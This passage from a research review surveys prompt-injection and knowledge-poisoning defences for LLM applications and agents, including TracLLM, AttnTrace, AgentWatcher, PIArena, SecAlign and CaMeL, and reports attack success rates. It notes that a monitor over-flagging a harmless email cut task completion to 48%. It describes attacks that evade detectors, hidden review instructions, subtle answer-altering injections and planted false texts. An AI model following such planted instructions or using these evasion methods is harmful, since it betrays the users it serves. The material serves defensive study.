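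Scoring each passage separately found the injected instructions almost as well as TracLLM did and took about five seconds. TracLLM had a larger advantage when the attacker split the attack across two texts that worked only together. It found 95% of these texts for prompt injection and 91% for false facts, while scoring passages separately found 14% and 36%. TracLLM's extra minutes of running time are therefore worthwhile mainly when an attacker splits the attack or an answer combines several sources.

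After a wrong answer, a developer can remove the passages TracLLM finds and ask the question again. With three injected instructions in the context, removing five passages cut the attack success rate to at most 3%, from a range of 77% to 96%. With three PoisonedRAG texts per question, the rate fell from 50% to 7% on Natural Questions, where 5% of answers matched the attacker's even without an attack. Removal worked less well on MS-MARCO, where the rate fell from 39% to 16%, compared with 9% without an attack.

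Asking an LLM which passages support its answer would take much less computation, but an attacker can interfere with that too. GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the false texts on Natural Questions, but only 50% after Wang and colleagues added a request not to cite them.

They also proved that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if K is large enough and the answer either requires all of those passages or appears whenever any one of them is present. The proof doesn't cover answers that fit neither pattern, such as one that needs passage A and either B or C.

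### Using attention weights instead

TracLLM is slow because it queries the LLM again for every combination of passages it tries. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026) avoids this by using the LLM's attention weights. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attention weight measures how strongly one token influences another. AttnTrace runs the context and the finished answer through the LLM and scores each passage by the weights between its tokens and the answer.

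AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging its five highest attention weights. Averaging all the weights works poorly because only a few tokens (often full stops) carry much of the signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead to the same answer, which lowers the score of each. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer competing passages appear together.

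The table compares the two methods. The first percentage is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and the second is the share of malicious passages found.

| Test | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, MuSiQue | 94%, 77%, 404 seconds | 99%, 81%, 22 seconds |
| Injected instructions, NarrativeQA | 96%, 84%, 645 seconds | 96%, 85%, 44 seconds |
| Injected instructions, QMSum | 98%, 77%, 359 seconds | 99%, 78%, 19 seconds |
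| False facts, Natural Questions | 89%, 89%, 144 seconds | 96%, 96%, 9 seconds |
| False facts, HotpotQA | 80%, 80%, 135 seconds | 95%, 95%, 8 seconds |
| False facts, MS-MARCO | 78%, 79%, 96 seconds | 89%, 89%, 6 seconds |

AttnTrace was about 15 to 20 times faster throughout, but it was clearly more accurate only on false facts. Companies do not reveal the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace uses a small open model as a stand-in. Removing the five passages picked this way cut the success rate of injections against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

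Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to give a positive review. An LLM had recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the segment with the hidden instruction first.

Attention weights can help prevent attacks as well. *PISanitizer* (2025), also from Jia's group, uses them to locate injected tokens, which it removes before the application's LLM answers. It is meant for long contexts, where an injected instruction is only a small part of the text and defences designed for short contexts work less well.

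When Wang and colleagues gave DataSentinel documents averaging about 11,000 words, it flagged every clean one. They then used AttnTrace to pick the three most influential passages and gave DataSentinel only those. False alarms fell to 6% or less, but DataSentinel now missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

### Checking an agent's actions

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a detector for agents that also narrows the text before checking it for injected instructions. When an agent is about to act, for example by sending money, an attribution LLM reads the user's task, the context and the proposed action. AgentWatcher finds the three places in the context with the highest attention weights and keeps each one, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, for a total of about 630 tokens. It finds them with a sliding window because dividing the text at fixed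 points could split an injected instruction.

A second LLM, the monitor, then compares these excerpts with a list of written rules, which users can change. One rule counts a request for something beyond the user's task as an injection, and another exempts instructions that the agent needs to follow to complete the task. The monitor briefly explains its decision and quotes any injection it finds, so a person can check the decision.

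AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. On six sets of long documents, at most 6% of attacks succeeded with AgentWatcher, compared with up to 89% without a defence.

Each check took 8.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only a list of risky actions, such as running system commands or using passwords, but this would miss attacks that use any other action.

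False alarms are also harder to avoid in more realistic settings. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes shopping and everyday tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48% of its tasks. When one user wanted to buy a pencil set, the monitor flagged an email in which an acquaintance asked for a light bulb and supplied her own password. The benchmark counts that email as harmless, though it looks a lot like an attack.

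If attribution misses the injected text, the monitor never receives it. The monitor still receives the proposed action, which may look suspicious on its own, but a harmful action can also look like a normal part of the task. Attribution does sometimes miss injected text, since keeping more excerpts stopped noticeably more attacks on AgentDojo. Misses seem rare with three excerpts, because giving the monitor the whole context produced the same results on AgentDojo. On the long documents, giving it the whole context was slightly worse overall, with up to 10% of attacks succeeding.

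An attacker who knows about AgentWatcher could try to cause such misses deliberately. Wang and colleagues tested attacks adapted to the defence. At most 9% succeeded, but the attacks mainly tried to mislead the monitor. In a more direct test, for AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues optimised malicious texts to attract little attention while still producing the attacker's answer. AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first in every successful attack. This is encouraging for AgentWatcher, which also relies on attention weights, but the test used a single small model and short factual questions rather than an agent's actions.

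## Retesting the defences and advice on securing applications, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 several groups had published defences that stopped almost every prompt injection in their own tests. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argued that these tests were too narrow, and they re-examined five of the defences with more tasks and stronger attacks. (Yuqi Jia is the first author and Jinyuan Jia the fourth of six.)

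### Harder tests for existing defences

StruQ and SecAlign retrain an LLM to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in the data. Their developers had reported that handwritten attacks almost never worked, and that a computer-optimised attack called GCG worked at most 4% of the time. But most of that evidence came from a single injected task, printing a fixed phrase. An LLM can learn to ignore that request and still follow others.

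Yuqi Jia and colleagues used the seven tasks from the 2023 benchmark, plus multiple-choice exam questions. The handwritten Combined Attack still had ASVs of only 0.03 to 0.14. GCG, which uses the LLM's parameters to adjust the separator until the LLM gives the attacker's answer, had much higher ASVs. The table shows the ASVs for GCG and for a version adapted to imitate the markers both defences use to distinguish instructions from data.

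| Test | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, GCG | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Seven tasks, adapted GCG | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Exam questions, GCG | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Exam questions, adapted GCG | 1.00 | 0.88 |

These figures come from only 50 cases for the seven tasks and 25 for the exam questions, but the gap from the original 4% is too large to be chance. Adapting an attack doesn't always help, since the same change made the Combined Attack slightly weaker against SecAlign, perhaps because it roughly doubled the length of the attack text.

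The original utility tests had a different weakness. A judge LLM compared the LLM's answers, both before and after retraining, with those of an older OpenAI model. Both versions won about equally often, but two LLMs can both beat a weak opponent even if one is clearly worse than the other. When Yuqi Jia and colleagues checked answers to the exam questions against the correct ones, accuracy fell from 45% to 35% with StruQ and to 34% with SecAlign.

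Researchers often rate detectors by AUC, the probability that a contaminated text gets a higher score than a clean one. An AUC of 1 means some threshold would separate the two perfectly, but whoever deploys the detector has to choose the threshold in advance. Attention Tracker, which looks for attention shifting from the user's instruction to an injected one, had an AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but still missed 69% of the attacks. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven tasks but flagged 89% of the clean data. Attacks adapted to Attention Tracker got past it in 66% to 100% of cases.

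The fifth defence was OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains an LLM to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over any in the data. OpenAI had used it in GPT-4o mini, but the Combined Attack still achieved ASVs of 0.68 and 0.75 against that model.

Yuqi Jia and colleagues recommend testing every defence on varied target and injected tasks, measuring utility against correct answers, and reporting false alarms and missed attacks. They also want designers to try seriously to break their own defences. They did not retest DataSentinel, a defence that five of the six researchers had recently published, but Jinyuan Jia's group retested it the following year.

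### PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which researchers can run any attack against any defence. Jia is the senior author. The group posted the paper in April 2026 and published it that July.

The main test in PIArena uses 13 datasets covering questions about short passages, information extraction, summarisation, RAG, long documents and code completion. Many older benchmarks use injected tasks unrelated to the document, such as naming the longest river in the world. In PIArena, an LLM writes each injected task to fit the document and the user's request. These tasks are of four kinds: sending the user to a phishing site, promoting a product, falsely claiming that the user's access has expired, and faking a system failure.

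Geng and colleagues tested eight defences, by default with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives averages over all datasets. A direct attack inserts the injected task unchanged. The adaptive attack tries many versions of the injected text and uses the defended application's responses to improve them.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, direct | ASR, Combined | ASR, adaptive |
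|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |

PISanitizer, the group's own defence, removes injected text before the LLM answers. It did very well against the Combined Attack without reducing utility, but the adaptive attack defeated it 86% of the time. SecAlign++, a successor to SecAlign, resisted attacks best among the defences that left the application usable, but utility was 16 points lower. Some of that loss may come from using a different LLM, since SecAlign++ changes the LLM itself. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but only because it also flagged most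 clean data.

The adaptive attack counts as successful if any of its versions works, while the Combined Attack is tried only once. The gap between them therefore reflects the number of attempts as well as the quality of the attacks. The test is still fair where a real attacker can try repeatedly and see the results, as with a public chatbot, but less so where the attacker can plant a text only once.

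The average attack success rate against DataSentinel, 45%, makes the defence look safer than it was on the texts where people could use it. On the four datasets with short passages, it kept utility at 98% or more, but the adaptive attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time. On one set of long documents, the adaptive attack succeeded only 11% of the time, but utility fell from 54% to 13% because DataSentinel blocked so much clean data.

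Geng and colleagues also report that utility with SecAlign++ fell to 45% under the adaptive attack. That average includes zeros for all six long-document datasets, even one where only 2% of attacks succeeded, so it probably reflects a measurement problem. Utility averaged 83% on the other seven datasets.

The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. All four detectors stopped every attack on the group's 2023 benchmark, but on AgentDojo, where the LLM acts through tools, DataSentinel only reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 32%. *PISmith* (March 2026), also from Jia's group, uses reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write injections against a given defence.

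### Newer models and less obvious attacks

Geng and colleagues also tested the direct attack on larger LLMs with no added defence, using questions about short passages. It succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced both (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026; Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Developers now report much lower rates of successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material an agent reads. The chat attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI had used injections from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% is weak evidence of how the model would do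 against a different attacker. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

An attack that has a low success rate on a single attempt can still pose a high risk over many. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

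Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested newer models in *On Task, Off Track*. For each document, they drew three of PIArena's injected tasks at random. At least one succeeded 0.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Gong and colleagues also told the models that the documents were untrusted, which may account for some of the improvement over GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

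They then wrote injected tasks that stay close to what the user asked for. Suppose a user wants a workshop announcement based on notes that give the starting time as 10 a.m. An attacker could add to the notes an instruction to print an unrelated word, or one to announce the workshop for 11 a.m. With the second instruction, the result would still look like a proper announcement.

With three attempts per document and no adaptation to the model, such attacks succeeded 33.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.2% against Claude Opus 5. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, the success rate was 3.2% on PIArena's injected tasks and 36.7% on these. Human reviewers found that about 9% of the intended answers were not wrong, far too few to explain the difference. These models seem to have learned to refuse requests that obviously abandon the user's task, but are much worse at refusing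 small changes to the answer.

### When the attack is only a false statement

Geng and colleagues also retested knowledge corruption, the PoisonedRAG attack that plants false statements instead of instructions. On Natural Questions with Qwen3-4B, it succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and between 44% and 82% of the time against seven of the eight defences. The eighth, Attention Tracker, cut the rate to 1% but also reduced utility from 91% to zero when there was no attack.

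DataSentinel was the best of the seven, at 44%. It is surprising that it helped at all, because it looks for instructions. It may have helped because the black-box version of PoisonedRAG puts the user's question into each false text, and a question can look like a request.

Geng and colleagues argue that prompt injection here becomes disinformation. The user wants an answer based on the context, and the LLM gives one. To prevent the attack, a defence would have to know which statements in the context are true, but neither it nor the LLM can check this. They see this as a fundamental difficulty for applications that take data from untrusted sources. They also cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or deceiving people into doing what the attacker wants.

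This is convincing for a defence that has only the text, but an application often has other information, such as where each text came from.

Suppose a shop's assistant answers questions about refunds from an internal database. The official policy page allows 30 days, and an employee adds five texts that give a 90-day limit. The application can give the policy page priority over texts that any employee can add, without working out which number is right. This works as long as the shop records who wrote each text and the attacker can't edit the policy page.

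Using several independent sources can also help. RobustRAG fails when one attacker supplies most of the passages, but an application that counted each author or website once would give five texts from one attacker only one vote. The attacker could then open more accounts or websites, so the protection depends on how hard that is, as it does with fake clients in federated learning.

Neither method helps if there is only one source. A job applicant can lie about having three years of experience without hiding an instruction in the résumé. Neither an LLM nor a human reader could detect the lie from the résumé alone, so the hiring manager would have to ask a former employer.

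The difficulty that Geng and colleagues describe is real, but applications can still stop some false text. They can often decide which sources to trust without judging each claim. A general-purpose detector can't make that decision because it requires knowledge of the particular application.

### Advice on securing applications

Jia and co-authors give most of their advice in their papers, where they treat any text from outside the application as untrusted and want researchers to test defences against attackers who adapt. Geng and colleagues followed this advice by publishing the 86% attack success rate against their own PISanitizer. After their results on knowledge corruption, they called for defences that verify content and for safeguards in the system around the LLM, because detecting instructions is not enough.

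On his homepage, Jia names transparency as one way to make these systems more trustworthy. His group's tracing tools, TracLLM and AttnTrace, reflect this, as do the written rules and explanations in AgentWatcher.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, also recommends safeguards around the LLM. It advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through, and to limit what the LLM can do and what its output can reach. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

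OWASP also acknowledged that prompt injection would not be in its top ten if the ranking depended only on recorded incidents. It said that security teams work hard to stop the attack, so few successful cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried the attack or victims had not noticed it. The ranking therefore reflects what practitioners worry about and is only weak evidence of how much damage prompt injection has done.

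Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", commented on a test in which about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent failed. He thinks the training of newer models is making the attack much harder. He still advises against using an LLM where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

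CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds this caution into an agent's design. It plans the agent's steps from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. The data can supply values, such as a date or an address, but cannot add a step. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction in the email to send money has no effect, because the plan contains no payment. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks a security policy before a tool uses the value.

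In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an attack that adapts using only the successes it observes. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five LLMs it also reduced utility the most when there was no attack. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, reduced utility by at most seven percentage points, and 7.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it on GPT-4o mini. On the same model, PIGuard, a filter, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

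Setting the steps in advance is hard when the user leaves them open. An agent asked to do everything on a to-do list, for example, must read the list before it knows what to do. Such requests also make filters less effective, because an injected task can look like just another item. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything.

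*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and tested eight defences, none of which was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that control an agent's actions used as much as three times the normal amount of computation, while others refused so often that the agent became useless for complex tasks. The paper adds that most benchmarks use requests that specify the whole task. This favours defences that ignore outside data, because the agent rarely needs that data to decide what to do.

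System design also offers limited protection against false information. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent has to take the amount and account number from the bill, and it would follow the same plan with a forged bill as with a real one. A policy could require the user to confirm any new account, but the user would then have to spot the forgery. When the user only asks a question, there may be no risky action to block, and the system can repeat false text from its database as an ordinary answer.
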